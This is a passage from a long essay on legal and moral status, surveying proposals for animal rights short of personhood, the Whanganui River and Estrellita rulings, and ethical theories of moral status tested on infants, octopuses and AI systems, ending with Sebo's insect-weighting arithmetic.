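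This version is probably better than Kurki's for commercial law, but it would classify a shell company with a bank account as a legal person and an elephant with a right to liberty as a non-person. That is fine if "legal person" is a technical term for anything that can take part in property dealings, but it would then be very strange to treat the term as a guide to moral status.

### Who should have which incident

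A lawyer in 1859 could have used Kurki's list to describe Amy's position accurately. She could be punished and owned, and she had very little protection. The list gives no grounds for calling this wrong, because the Bundle Theory describes what a legal status consists of. Deciding who deserves which incident takes a moral or political argument.

Folková identifies the point at which Kurki himself turns to ethics. He wants to know who can be a passive legal person, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

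1. Passive legal personhood consists mainly of claim-rights.
2. Only beings of ultimate value, which matter for their own sake, can hold claim-rights.
3. Only sentient beings have ultimate value.
4. So only sentient beings can be passive legal persons.

Only step 1 comes from the Bundle Theory. Kurki takes step 2 from Joseph Raz and step 3 from Matthew Kramer. Kramer counts as sentient most vertebrates, foetuses in the last three months of pregnancy, and born human beings except those with anencephaly, a condition in which most of the brain never develops. Someone can accept the whole list of incidents and still reject steps 2 and 3. Folková uses the Whanganui River as an example. Kurki assigns the river's legal position to the sentient beings who depend on the river, but not to the plants or the water. Someone who shares the Māori view of the river would disagree with Kurki about what has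 value, but would not need to change the table.

Even if Kurki is right about sentience, his argument only shows who *can* have passive incidents. It makes most vertebrates eligible, from elephants to trout, but does not establish whether a trout should have standing.

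## Legal protection without full personhood

Several legislatures have declared that animals are not things, without making them persons. Poland did so in 1997. In 2015 France changed its civil code to describe pets and some other animals as "living beings gifted with sensitivity", according to Cupp's *Animals as More Than “Mere Things,” but Still Property*. In 2018 the Brussels parliament voted unanimously to class an animal as "a living being endowed with sensitivity, interests of its own and dignity" (quoted in Pallotta's *Brussels Recognizes Animals as Sentient Beings Distinct from Objects*).

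These declarations changed less than their wording suggests. Québec's civil code has called animals sentient for ten years, but Practice Source's *Legal categories for animals still divide — and limit — animal rights* points out that property rules still apply to them. In 2014 the Polish Supreme Court held that an animal cannot be the victim of a crime of animal cruelty because it is not a person. Under Polish law, animals are therefore neither things nor persons. The legislature has not said what they are instead, though legal scholars have made several suggestions.

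### Simple and fundamental rights

The most modest suggestion is that animals already have legal rights. Stucki calls these simple rights in *Towards a Theory of Legal Animal Rights* (2020), and thinks lawyers can derive them from existing welfare laws. For example, a law that requires pigs to be stunned before slaughter may give a pig a right to be stunned. Stucki regards such rights as weak and imperfect at best. Usually only a public prosecutor can enforce them, and a right to be stunned does not protect the pig from being killed.

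Fundamental rights are the strong legal rights that Stucki thinks animals ought to have in future. The distinction between these and simple rights is useful when newspapers report that some country has "given animals rights", because readers can ask which kind. It does not explain how to get from simple rights to fundamental ones. *Transition rather than Revolution* (Bernet Kempers, 2022) suggests that legislators can strengthen simple rights gradually, without first making animals persons. For example, they might require larger cages for hens, then require perches, and then ban cages. It is uncertain whether such steps would ever lead to a right not to be killed.

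### Living property

*Living Property* (Favre, 2010) proposes that animals stay property but acquire rights against their owners. Lawyers recognise three main kinds of property: land, movable goods and intellectual property. Animals count as movable goods, but Favre wants a fourth category for them because, unlike other goods, they have interests of their own.

He lists eight rights for animals: not to be put to prohibited uses, not to be harmed, to receive care, to have living space, to have a suitable owner, to own property, to benefit from contracts and to sue for injuries. Living space takes the place of liberty, so a chimpanzee could complain about her cage but not about having an owner. A sow would be entitled to soil to root in, even if no test showed that concrete distressed her. Owners who could not provide these things would lose the animal without compensation. Some of the rights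 are more adventurous. If a racehorse won $100,000, for example, the owner would have to set aside part of the prize for the horse.

Favre divides animals' legal protections into those that only prosecutors can enforce, those that private people and charities can enforce, and those that an animal's own lawyer can enforce in the animal's name. Nearly all the protections that American animals have are of the first kind. North Carolina is an exception, because it lets private groups bring civil suits under its cruelty law. The Animal Legal Defense Fund, a campaigning charity, used this law to sue a couple who kept more than 300 dogs in terrible conditions. The court transferred ownership of the dogs to the charity, which found homes for almost all of them. Prosecutors brought charges only after the charity had sued, and Favre doubts that they would have done so otherwise.

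In New York, an 1867 law allowed the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals to prosecute people accused of animal cruelty itself. The society took 949 cases to court in 1889. The state later took this power back.

The scheme's weak point is how legislators choose which rights to grant. Favre presumes that people may use animals in any way legislators have not forbidden, and he expects legislators to protect whichever interests attract enough political support. Cats fare better than chickens under this rule. Favre himself objects to the broad exemptions for farms and zoos. He says that, in theory, a Michigan zookeeper who let an animal starve to death could not face criminal charges.

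### Non-personal subjects

Tomasz Pietrzykowski, a Polish legal philosopher, thinks that neither existing kind of legal person suits animals. Lawmakers recognise companies as legal persons because this is useful to humans, but protecting animals will often inconvenience humans. Natural persons have the right sort of moral claims, but lawyers associate natural personhood with duties and with abilities that most animals lack.

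Under Kurki's Bundle Theory, a being can have some rights without being a person. This leaves room for another category, whose members Pietrzykowski calls non-personal subjects of law. In *Zwierzęta jako nieosobowe podmioty prawa*, Elżanowski and Pietrzykowski (2013) propose this status for vertebrates, and for other animals if scientists find that they have experiences too. They think great apes might count as persons, with some limitations.

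A non-personal subject would have one strong right, which is that people take its basic interests into account in decisions that significantly affect its life. A representative could go to court if they failed to do so. Judges would then apply proportionality, a test they already use when rights conflict. If a ministry approved a new kind of cage for hens, a judge would ask roughly these questions:

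1. Is cheaper egg production a legitimate aim?
2. Does the cage serve that aim?
3. Would a less harmful cage serve it as well?
4. Is the saving worth what the hens lose?

(Britain's sentience act of 2022 has a similar purpose, but relies on a committee that reports on ministers, not on a court.)

The fourth question is the difficult one, because a right to have one's interests considered does not determine how much weight they get. A judge who thinks a hen's interests matter very little can consider them and still approve the cage. Pietrzykowski accepts that the right is vague and counts this in its favour. He thinks legal theory can only provide a framework that people fill in as their views change, and that a more ambitious proposal would provoke a backlash. He may be right about the politics, but under his proposal better protection for hens would depend on a change in public opinion.

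### Legal beings

Maneesha Deckha, a Canadian law professor, has no such patience with property. Her argument in *Animals as Legal Beings* (2021) goes roughly like this:

1. Lawyers modelled the legal person on a rational, independent human adult.
2. Animals can therefore become persons only by resembling him, which favours chimpanzees over hens.
3. As long as animals are property, people can exploit them.
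4. So animals need a status that is neither personhood nor property.

Deckha calls this status beingness. It rests on the facts that animals have bodies, live in relationships and are vulnerable. Nobody could own a legal being or treat it as a resource.

Step 2 fits the American habeas corpus petitions, which relied on autonomy, but babies are legal persons without being autonomous, so an advocate could ask for personhood on the ground of sentience alone. A larger problem is that Deckha is in effect asking legislatures to end animal farming. Replacing the word "person" will not persuade a legislature that is unwilling to do that, and a willing one could probably do it whatever term the law used.

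### Four kinds of animal person

Most people who propose legal personhood for animals do not explain how much protection it would bring. In *Four Kinds of Nonhuman Animal Legal Personification*, Chauvet sorts their proposals by what people would still be allowed to do to the animal. He builds on the work of another French jurist, Jean-Pierre Marguénaud.

- A *technical* person is a mere tool, as companies usually are. Nobody owes it anything for its own sake.
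- A *quasi-technical* person has some protection, but people may still kill it for their own purposes. In 2018 the French legislator Olivier Falorni proposed making animals natural persons, and added that this would not stop people from killing them.
- A *quasi-anthropomorphic* person has all its basic interests protected, including its life. But it may still have an owner, or the penalties for harming it may be lower than for harming a human being.
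- An *anthropomorphic* person has the same protection as a human being. A Romanian bill of 2014 would have given this status to dolphins, with equivalent penalties for anyone who violated their rights.

Chauvet wants animals to become legal persons, but not cows, at least for now. He thinks that if cows became persons and still went to the slaughterhouse, people would conclude that an animal person is not worth much, and campaigners would lose their most effective term. He would start with animals such as dogs, cats and great apes because people do not kill them for food, and he would say openly that this reason is political and not based on any deficiency in cows.

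Chauvet's argument relies on the public inferring moral status from legal status. He expects people to think more of an animal once it is a legal person, and less of animal persons in general if farmers can kill them. People may reason this way, even though the inference is unsound. He admits that he has no empirical evidence that legal personhood improves the treatment of animals. His plan also starts with the animals that people already treat best.

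For a caged hen and a zoo elephant, the proposals would work out roughly like this:

| | Caged hen | Zoo elephant | Who could go to court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rights (Stucki) | Whatever welfare law gives her now, often with exemptions for farming | Protection from cruelty | Usually only a prosecutor |
| Living property (Favre) | Room to scratch and search for food, though her owner may still kill her | More space, or a ban on keeping elephants in zoos | A prosecutor, a charity or her own lawyer, depending on the right |
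| Non-personal subject (Pietrzykowski) | Officials must weigh her interests against cheaper eggs | Officials must weigh her interests against the zoo's | An authorised representative |
| Beingness (Deckha) | Nobody may own or farm her | Nobody may own or exhibit her | A human representative |
| Quasi-anthropomorphic person (Chauvet) | Nothing for now | Protection of her life and other basic interests | Mainly a prosecutor |

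### Stone's guardians

Whatever rights an animal has, a human being must enforce them. The best-known argument for giving this job to a guardian is in Christopher Stone's *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972), which is about natural objects that most people think cannot feel anything. Stone asked what it would mean for a stream to have legal rights. Traditionally, if a factory poisoned a stream, only someone with rights in the water, such as a landowner downstream, could sue. He might not bother, or might be polluting the stream himself. If he did sue, the judge would consider only his losses, and if he won, he would not have to spend the damages on restoring the stream.

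Stone thought that something has legal rights of its own when three conditions hold:

1. Someone can sue on its behalf, even if no owner wants to.
2. The court takes account of the injury to it, as well as injuries to people.
3. The remedy benefits it, for example by paying to clean the water.

Judges already appoint guardians for people who cannot manage their own affairs. Stone proposed that friends of a forest or stream could ask a court to appoint them as its guardians in the same way. The idea reached the US Supreme Court almost at once. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, wanted to stop Disney from building a ski resort at Mineral King, a valley in California. The court held that the club could not sue because it had not claimed that its members would suffer any injury. Justice William Douglas dissented, citing Stone, and argued that the suit should be in the valley's name.

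Critics ask how a guardian could know what a stream wants. Stone replied that he can tell when his lawn needs water with more confidence than the Attorney General can tell whether the United States wants to appeal a judgment. This answers only about half of the objection, because the lawn needs water only if somebody wants it to stay green. Without water, tougher plants would replace the grass, and it is hard to say for whom this would be worse. Some things are good or bad for an elephant even if her guardian misjudges them, but a stream's guardian has to take a standard from somewhere else, such as the condition of the water before a factory opened.

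### The Whanganui River

In 2017, New Zealand's parliament passed an act that made the Whanganui River a legal person. Under the act, the name Te Awa Tupua covers the whole river from the mountains to the sea, including its tributaries. Two people jointly serve as its guardian, one nominated by the Māori tribes with interests in the river and the other by the government. The two must speak for the river and promote its health and wellbeing. The government also provided a NZ$30 million fund and transferred the parts of the riverbed it owned to the river.

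The river has fewer powers than the headlines suggested. It does not own its water, and the act left private property rights in place. A hydroelectric scheme still diverts water from the river's upper reaches. Officials making decisions under certain other laws must recognise the river's status and provide for the values listed in the act, but the guardians have no general veto.

Other countries have tried similar measures. Gellers (2021), in *Rights for Robots*, mentions the Atrato River in Colombia, the Ganges in India and nearly 100 American municipal ordinances, passed or pending, on the rights of nature. A state court declared the Ganges a legal person in March 2017, but by July the Supreme Court had suspended the ruling, after the state government asked, among other things, who would have to pay if the river flooded.

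The law that makes the Whanganui River a legal person does not seem to be protecting a mind, because the river's guardians never have to show that it feels anything. Whanganui Māori regard the river as an ancestor, and have a saying that means "I am the river and the river is me", but the guardians' powers do not depend on anyone sharing this view.

The act's history suggests that it protects a people and their relationship with the river. Whanganui Māori had contested the government's control of the river since the nineteenth century, and the act settled their claim. If a future government took the river back and cleaned it thoroughly, the fish would benefit, but the government would have broken its agreement with the Whanganui tribes. The act does more than protect the tribes' beliefs, since they also gained an apology, money and a say in decisions.

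The ecosystem also benefits, because the guardians must look after the river's health. But an ecosystem's interests, if it has any, are not the same as those of each animal in it. If an introduced species of fish were crowding out the native eels, the guardians might well support poisoning the introduced fish, which can probably suffer as much as the eels can.

New Zealand law grants legal personhood to the Whanganui River but not to sheepdogs, so legal personhood there is very poor evidence of which beings have minds.

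### Estrellita

Ecuador's 2008 constitution gives rights to nature, including respect for its existence and life cycles, and allows anyone to call on the authorities to enforce them. In January 2022, the country's Constitutional Court applied these rights to a single monkey.

Estrellita was a woolly monkey who left the forest when she was about a month old. She then lived for 18 years in the home of Ana Beatriz Burbano, a librarian. It is illegal to keep a wild animal in this way, and in September 2019 officials seized Estrellita and took her to a zoo, where she died within a month. Burbano, who had apparently not heard of the death, petitioned for habeas corpus and asked for Estrellita back, with a licence to keep her. The lower courts refused. The Constitutional Court then took up the case to decide whether animals have constitutional rights, and held by seven votes to two that they do.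 The majority's reasoning was roughly this:

1. Nature has rights under the constitution.
2. Animals are part of nature.
3. The rights of nature protect individual animals as well as species and ecosystems, because each animal has value of its own.
4. So individual animals have rights, which vary with the needs and way of life of their species.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. A forest's right to exist does not obviously give each monkey in it a right of its own, just as a football club's right to exist does not give each player a right to stay in the team. The judges got from the forest's right to the monkeys' rights by claiming that animals have individual value. That moral claim may well be true, but it is not in the constitution's article on nature.

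The court found that both sides had violated Estrellita's rights. Taking her from the forest and keeping her in a house had deprived her of the life of a woolly monkey. The officials had moved her to a zoo without first examining how 18 years among humans had affected her. The ruling came too late to help Estrellita, so the remedies were for other animals. The court told the environment ministry to write rules on the treatment of captive wild animals. It gave the national ombudsman six months to draft a bill on animal rights, and the legislature two years to pass one.

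The ruling gave animals rights without making them persons, and it avoided the duty test because nobody expects nature to have duties. But because these rights come from nature, they help a monkey in a forest much more than a hen in a shed. The judges said that a predator does not violate the rights of its prey, and they accepted that people may eat animals too.

The rights of nature can also conflict with the rights of animals. In Ecuador's Galápagos Islands, conservationists have killed more than 100,000 goats because the goats were eating the vegetation that giant tortoises depend on. A guardian representing the islands would have approved, but one representing the goats would have pointed out that a goat can suffer as much as a woolly monkey.

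### Whether ownership defeats protection

Gary Francione thinks that reforms will keep failing as long as animals are property. His argument is roughly this:

1. People own animals in order to use them.
2. When an owner's interests conflict with an animal's, judges ask whether the harm was necessary for the use, and take the use itself for granted.
3. So the animal loses whenever its interests would seriously get in the way.
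4. So animals will have effective protection only when they are no longer property.

This objection applies mainly to Favre's proposal. Deckha agrees with Francione about ownership, and Pietrzykowski suggests that a new legal relationship, closer to guardianship, might replace ownership.

Francione's best evidence comes from farming. Michigan's cruelty law exempts standard agricultural practices, so a farmer can lawfully do to a pig what would be a crime if he did it to a dog. *Sentience and Intrinsic Worth as a Pluralist Foundation for Fundamental Animal Rights* concludes that welfare laws have failed to protect most animals from "routine and systematic ill treatment". This criticism is mainly about what the laws permit. It is harder to judge how well officials enforce the rules that do apply, because nobody can count unreported cruelty. The law doesn't fully protect pets either. Chauvet,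 who disagrees with Francione, reports that a French owner can have a vet kill a healthy pet he no longer wants.

*Centering Animality in Law and Liberation* goes further and argues that property status makes animals "invisible before the law". This is an exaggeration, since the North Carolina court took 300 dogs from their owners. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues more carefully that ownership need not include a right to cause suffering, but that calling animals property may encourage officials to take their interests less seriously.

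History also counts against step 4. According to Favre, some American states did not treat dogs as property until the twentieth century, so before then people there could not call the police when someone stole or killed a dog. Wild deer have no owners today, and hunters shoot them legally. Ending ownership therefore protects an animal only if legislators also forbid people to harm it, and they can forbid much of that harm without ending ownership. Chauvet adds that a dog without an owner would still live among people who could hurt it. Francione accepts this and concludes that people should care for the domestic animals now alive but breed no more of them.

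One argument for intermediate categories is that they can match an animal's interests better than the full set of a person's rights, many of which would be useless to it. Another is that legislators might adopt them. A review of Favre's later book, *The Future of Animal Law*, makes the second point about his idea that an animal could be the beneficial owner of itself, through a trust, while a human keeps the legal title. Lawyers could develop this idea within existing property law, whereas abolishing the ownership of animals would have enormous effects on economies everywhere.

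Francione can reply that reforms are easy to pass because they don't address the main problem. Cupp, who gives this reply some support, recommends stronger welfare laws partly because he thinks the welfare approach needs them to survive as an alternative to animal rights. If Cupp is right, each reform makes personhood less likely.

But reforms can also lead to further reforms. In 2008 Californians voted to ban the most cramped cages for hens and similar confinement for pigs and calves. Ten years later they voted for stricter rules, which also cover eggs and meat from other states. The first vote evidently did not persuade them that the problem was solved. The hens are still property, though, and farmers still kill them when they stop laying enough eggs.

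## What ethics offers instead, and how to act when unsure

Whether legislators make hens persons, living property or something in between, they need a reason to think hens matter. Moral philosophers have offered several, and each applies to a different set of beings. Newborn infants, octopuses and AI systems make good test cases. Infants can feel but can't yet reason, and AI systems may one day reason without feeling anything. Octopuses are clever, but their last common ancestor with us lived more than 500 million years ago.

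### Sentience

Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975) made the best-known case for sentience. Its argument is short:

1. Suffering is bad for whoever suffers.
2. The sufferer's species is no better a reason to discount suffering than race or sex would be.
3. So any being's suffering counts as much as the like suffering of any other being.
4. A being that can neither suffer nor enjoy anything has no interests to count.

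The philosopher Robert Jones quotes Singer's claim that if a being cannot suffer or experience enjoyment, "there is nothing to take into account". Jones tests this idea by asking readers to choose between destroying the Rosetta Stone and destroying one bacterium. Being alive does not obviously give the bacterium a stronger claim to be spared, but the choice would be harder if bacteria could feel pain.

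Beings can be treated differently even when their suffering counts equally. A slap that a horse barely notices would badly hurt a baby, so it is worse to slap the baby. On Singer's view, an infant's pain counts fully, and so does the pain of an octopus or an AI system, if it has any.

Whether an AI system could be conscious is an open question. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) describes a dispute between biological naturalists, who think consciousness is a biological phenomenon, and computational functionalists, who think it does not depend on what a system is made of. In a 2020 survey that Bradley and Saad cite, about half the philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, and 22 percent rejected it or leaned against it.

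Many readers disagree with Singer about killing. He thinks that killing someone with plans for the future wrongs her in a way that a painless death does not wrong a newborn, who has no plans. He still thinks killing an infant is nearly always terrible, but mainly because of what it does to the parents, whereas most people think the main victim is the baby.

Another difficulty is that sentience, like most of the other properties philosophers have proposed, comes in degrees. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* points out that a theory then has to justify both why the property matters and how much of it is enough. Singer can answer that any amount is enough, and that a creature with very faint feelings has less at stake.

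### Being the subject of a life

Tom Regan thought that Singer valued the wrong thing. He argued that if only pleasure and suffering matter, individuals are like cups, worth nothing apart from what they hold, and there is no objection to harming one if others gain more than it loses. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), he argues that individuals themselves have value. Anyone who is "the subject of a life" has this value, and all such subjects have it equally. Such a subject has desires, memories, feelings and some sense of its own future, and its life can go well or badly for it whether or not it is useful to others.

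Regan was sure that his criterion covers normal mammals over a year old. He was less sure about newborn babies, and recommended giving them the benefit of the doubt. An octopus might qualify, since it learns and remembers, though it is hard to say whether it has a sense of its future. An AI system would need desires, feelings and a welfare of its own to qualify. Regan offered his criterion as sufficient for inherent value without insisting that it was necessary, so a being that fails it may still have inherent value.

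In Regan's lifeboat example, four adults and a dog are in a boat that can hold only four. Regan says the dog should go overboard, and he would say the same of a million dogs. Critics ask how this fits with his claim that they all have equal value. Regan replies that they do, but that a dog loses less by dying because it has fewer opportunities ahead of it. This answer is reasonable, but it requires comparing lives across species, which equal value had seemed to make unnecessary.

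### Reason, and Korsgaard's argument for animals

Immanuel Kant held that rational beings are ends in themselves, so nobody may treat them merely as tools. An AI system that could really act on moral reasons would qualify, whatever it was made of, but an octopus would not. Kant thought that a man who shoots his old dog because it can no longer work wrongs nobody, although he damages his own capacity for kindness, and people will suffer for that later. An infant qualifies only if infancy counts as an early stage in the life of a rational being.

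Christine Korsgaard accepts much of Kant's starting point and rejects what he says about the dog. Her argument in *Fellow Creatures* (2018) goes roughly like this:

1. When I pursue something because it is good for me, I treat it as worth pursuing.
2. In doing so I treat myself as a being whose good matters.
3. Much of what I pursue, such as food, comfort and company, is good for me because I am an animal, not because I can reason.
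4. So I am committed to thinking that the good of other animals matters too.

Korsgaard still thinks human beings are special, because only they can make moral laws and be bound by them. But these laws can also protect creatures that had no part in making them. They protect an octopus if things can be good or bad from its own point of view. A car needs oil, but it has no point of view from which running dry is bad, and the same may be true of an AI system that feels nothing.

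The last step is the doubtful one. A critic can say that my hunger matters because I have reflected on it and decided to eat, and that an animal never makes such a decision. Korsgaard answers that reflection doesn't create the good in question. Someone with toothache who decides to see a dentist is responding to a pain that was already bad for her, and a horse's toothache is bad for the horse in the same way, even though the horse can't decide to see a dentist.

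### Capabilities

Martha Nussbaum argues that avoiding pain is only part of a good life. Each kind of creature has its own ways of living well, and people do it an injustice when they wrongfully prevent it from pursuing them. Her list for animals in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) includes health, play, relationships and some control over their surroundings. An elephant in a small enclosure might be free of pain but still unable to walk far or choose her companions. Nussbaum's later book *Justice for Animals* limits claims of justice to sentient creatures, which includes infants and very probably octopuses but excludes any AI system that cannot feel.

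Tigers live well by killing gazelles, which harms the gazelles. Nussbaum replies that a tiger needs to exercise its hunting abilities but can do so without harming another animal. She reports that the Bronx Zoo gave a tiger a large ball on a rope, heavy and resistant enough to substitute for prey. This works better in a zoo than in the wild, where people would have to supply tigers with the substitutes.

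AI systems raise a different difficulty because a company decides what its system will be like, whereas nobody designed the tiger's way of life. If a company built a sentient system that most liked answering customer complaints, the theory would seem to imply that the system flourishes by answering them all day. The theory's defenders would need to criticise the company's design, and a list drawn from the natural lives of animals gives them little help in doing so.

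### Relationships

David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh reject the method all these theories share, of choosing a property and then looking for it in each candidate. They argue that philosophers have never agreed on the property and that nobody can look directly into another mind to check for it. People do not use this method in practice either. Parents, for example, do not examine a baby for sentience before deciding to care for her. Coeckelbergh therefore starts from the relationships that people and other beings are in. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) quotes Gunkel's description of "a mode of responding to and taking responsibility for others".

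This approach readily includes infants. It gives weaker support for the moral status of octopuses because few people ever get to know one, although a diver who visits the same octopus every day may come to think he owes her something. An AI system could matter morally even if no one has settled whether it is conscious.

One worry is that people respond to appearances. In 2017, Saudi Arabia announced a form of citizenship for Sophia, a robot with a woman's face, as Gellers describes. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) lists the exploitation of vulnerable users among the risks of wrongly attributing consciousness to AI. A company that wants its chatbot to gain moral status through attachment has an incentive to make it charming. Relationships can also fail to protect those who most need it, such as an abandoned child or a prisoner whom everyone hates.

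Gunkel can reply that he is asking people to respond better to others, not endorsing their existing attachments, and that property tests have a bad record too. White people often justified slavery by denying that black people were fully rational. But calling that denial false means saying that enslaved people were fully rational all along, which is a claim about a property. Relationships explain quite well why I owe more to my own dog than to a stranger's, but they don't explain why it is wrong to kick the stranger's dog.

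### Persons who feel nothing

In July 2026 Ned Howells-Whitaker and Seth Lazar argued that the debate about AI has concentrated too much on sentience. They use the American philosopher John Rawls's conception of a person, which he designed so that citizens of different religions and philosophies could all accept it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In questions of political justice, whoever has two "moral powers" is a full and equal member of society.
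2. One power is a sense of justice, the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation and keep to them even when cheating would pay.
3. The other is the ability to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, which is roughly a view of what makes one's life worthwhile.
4. Neither power requires sentience.
5. So an AI system that feels nothing could be a person.

They do not think any current system has these powers, or that future ones will develop them by accident. Developers would probably have to build them deliberately. To be a person, the system would also have to last. A copy of a model that ran for a few minutes could perhaps be sentient, but they doubt it could be a person.

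To defend step 4, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar imagine a society in which such systems work alongside human beings, obey the law and help to produce its wealth. When the proceeds are shared, the humans tell the systems that they get nothing because they have no feelings. The systems could argue their case, and everyone could see that they had kept their side of the bargain, but no argument would ever get them a share. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar say these are not terms of cooperation at all.

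A tractor also contributes to the harvest and gets none of it, but they answer that a tractor can neither keep an agreement nor ask for the reasons behind one. That seems right, and it shows that feelings are not necessary for *taking part* in fair cooperation. It is harder to say whether a system that feels nothing could lose anything by being cheated. They mention an artist who cares only about the work and not at all about being happy, which shows that a person's goals need not be about feelings. But the artist can feel, and it is less clear that failure would be bad for someone who had never felt anything. They reply that theories of welfare differ on this, and that a liberal state should not choose among them when deciding who is a citizen.

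The argument from "shrimpy qualia" is less persuasive. Suppose that a system with both powers and no feelings receives an upgrade that makes it as sentient as a shrimp. If persons must be sentient, the upgrade takes it from having no moral standing to being a full person, which seems too large a change for so small a cause. But small additions often have large effects when everything else is already in place, as when the last required signature brings a treaty into force.

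Their objection to *measuring* sentience is stronger. If personhood required feeling things as strongly as a typical human does, someone with a condition that dulls pleasure and pain might fail the test. Even people who were certain to pass could reasonably find being tested insulting.

The theory has a problem with infants, much like the one that troubled the New York judges in the case of Tommy the chimpanzee. Rawls includes babies because they have the potential to develop the two powers, but he put off discussing people who never will. He left animals outside justice altogether, though he thought that people owe them compassion. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's claim that personhood matters more than sentience is therefore plausible for a machine that could reason, make promises and revise its aims, but it doesn't help an octopus.

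We could accept such persons without giving them all the rights of human beings. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar consider four responses: adding a sentience requirement to Rawls's conception, rejecting the conception (as Lazar once did), extending it to machines on the same terms as humans, or rethinking what different kinds of persons would owe one another. They tentatively prefer the last, partly because it is unclear how many votes a system that can copy itself should have. Hoel and Aguirre raise a similar worry in their case against AI personhood.

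### More than one way to matter

The theories give these verdicts on the three test cases:

| Ground | Newborn infant | Octopus | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience (Singer) | Yes | Yes, if it can feel | Only if it can feel |
| Subject of a life (Regan) | Gets the benefit of the doubt | Perhaps | Only with desires, feelings and a welfare of its own |
| Rational agency (Kant) | As an early stage of a rational life | No | Yes, if it can act on moral reasons |
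| Having a good of one's own (Korsgaard) | Yes | Yes, if things can be good or bad from its point of view | On the same condition, or as a rational agent |
| Capabilities (Nussbaum) | Yes | Very probably | Only if it can feel |
| Relationships (Gunkel, Coeckelbergh) | Yes | Depends on how people encounter it | Possibly, whether or not it can feel |
| Two moral powers (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar) | A person through her potential | Not a person, but owed compassion | A person, if it has both powers |

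These accounts of moral status conflict less than they seem to. Someone can owe money because she borrowed it, because she broke a window or because of a tax, and moral status could likewise have more than one ground. In *Moral Circle Explosion*, Jeff Sebo (2022) suggests that being rational, being sentient and being alive might each create different kinds of duties, and that particular relationships might add others. On this view, Singer is right that suffering is enough to make a being matter, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar may be right that the two moral powers are also enough. The accounts conflict when someone claims that only one of these is enough.

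If there are several sufficient grounds for moral status, showing that a being lacks one of them is not enough to show that it has no moral status. The New York judges argued that a chimpanzee cannot bear duties. Even if that rules out moral agency, it has no bearing on Tommy's capacity to suffer.

Mary Anne Warren worked out a combined account of this kind in 1997. Ladak, a researcher at the Sentience Institute, quotes her definition of having moral status as being "morally considerable". Her account has seven principles, which amount roughly to this:

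- Nobody should kill or harm a living thing without a good reason.
- Nobody should kill sentient beings or make them suffer unless there is no other feasible way to achieve something important.
- Moral agents have full and equal basic rights.
- Sentient human beings who are not moral agents have the same rights, within the limits of their abilities.
- Living things that matter to an ecosystem deserve more protection than their own features would earn them.
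- So do animals that belong to a community with human beings.
- Moral agents should respect one another's views about what has moral status, as far as they reasonably can.

Warren's account gives an infant full basic rights and rules out cruelty to an octopus. It could count an AI system as a moral agent. It also explains why someone may owe more to a sheepdog than to a wild fox with a similar mind. And it explains why a New Zealander who does not regard the Whanganui River as an ancestor still has a reason to treat it with care.

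The drawback is that Warren's principles can conflict and, unlike Singer's approach, give no common measure for adding up what is at stake. On the Galápagos Islands, the ecosystem principle favours the tortoises, while the one about suffering protects the goats that eat their food. Warren ranks some of her principles above others, but someone still has to judge whether saving the tortoises is important enough to justify killing the goats, and whether the tortoises could feasibly be saved another way.

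Critics can also say that the fourth principle just assumes the answer people want about infants. It does look suspiciously like the arguments for a species criterion. Warren defends it partly by pointing out that human societies depend on caring for the young, which is a reason based on relationships rather than on species as such. That is a better reason than a bare appeal to human genes, though a society that depended equally on its elephants would have to treat them the same way.

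### A one-in-a-thousand chance

Even people who agree on a ground may not know who meets it. In his later article, Sebo, in *Insects, AI Systems, and the Future of Legal Personhood*, argues that this uncertainty is itself a reason to include more beings. His example is drunk driving. It may have only a one in a thousand chance of killing someone, and it is wrong anyway. (A demolition crew may be a closer comparison. It searches a building that is almost certainly empty, because the doubt is about whether there is anyone to hurt.) The argument continues:

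1. If a being has a non-negligible chance of mattering, people should give it some weight in decisions that affect it.
2. A chance of at least one in a thousand is non-negligible.
3. Many insects, and some future AI systems, have at least that chance.
4. So people should give them some moral weight.
5. Whoever deserves some moral weight deserves some legal consideration.
6. If the law divides everything into persons and non-persons, whoever deserves legal consideration should be a person.
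7. So, if the law keeps that division, many insects and some future AI systems should be legal persons.

Some insects respond to painkillers much as humans do, and researchers have taught honeybees to tell paintings by Monet from paintings by Picasso. Whether this evidence adds up to one chance in a thousand of sentience is a matter of judgment. Sebo mainly argues against putting the chance any lower, because we understand other minds poorly and people have often excluded beings when it suited them. A sceptic may object that being unable to rule out sentience doesn't justify giving it one chance in a thousand, since we can't strictly rule it out for a kettle either. Answering that objection takes positive evidence of sentience, and there is more of it for bees than for kettles.

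Steps 5 and 6 argue from morality to law, the reverse of inferring that a non-person does not matter. Sebo calls this direct route compelling but does not rely on it. Instead he considers four theories that base legal personhood on species, contracts, community or capacities, and gives them deliberately unfavourable odds. These odds are illustrative rather than measured.

Suppose that the species theory has a one in four chance of being right. Each of the other theories has a demanding version and a lenient one, and each version gets one chance in eight. Suppose also that insects have no chance of being persons under the species theory or any demanding version, and one chance in eight under each lenient version. The total is

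3 × 1/8 × 1/8 = 3/64,

or slightly less than 5 percent. Sebo thinks that is plainly too much to ignore.

The calculation is sound, but it assumes that the correct theory of legal personhood is a fact we can be uncertain about, like whether anyone is in a building. A legalist will deny this, because lawmakers decide who is a legal person, but can still accept steps 1 to 4, which are about morality. Step 6 is also optional, since several countries already have legal categories between persons and things. Sebo only slightly prefers the two-way division between persons and things, and says that protecting these beings for their own sakes matters most. His argument best supports that more modest conclusion.

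### When tiny chances swamp everything else

Sebo cites an estimate that one quintillion insects are alive at any time, or about 120 million for every human. If each insect gets even a little moral weight, their combined weight might exceed that of everything else.

Take a town that is thinking of spraying a marsh to kill mosquitoes, which would spare five people a serious illness. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that there is one chance in a thousand that insects can suffer, and that if they can, an insect's death by poison is one thousandth as bad as one of those illnesses. The harm to the insects, measured in human illnesses, then depends on how the town handles the uncertainty:

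| How the town counts | One million insects | 100 million insects |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplies the harm by its probability | 1 | 100 |
| Assumes that they can suffer | 1,000 | 100,000 |

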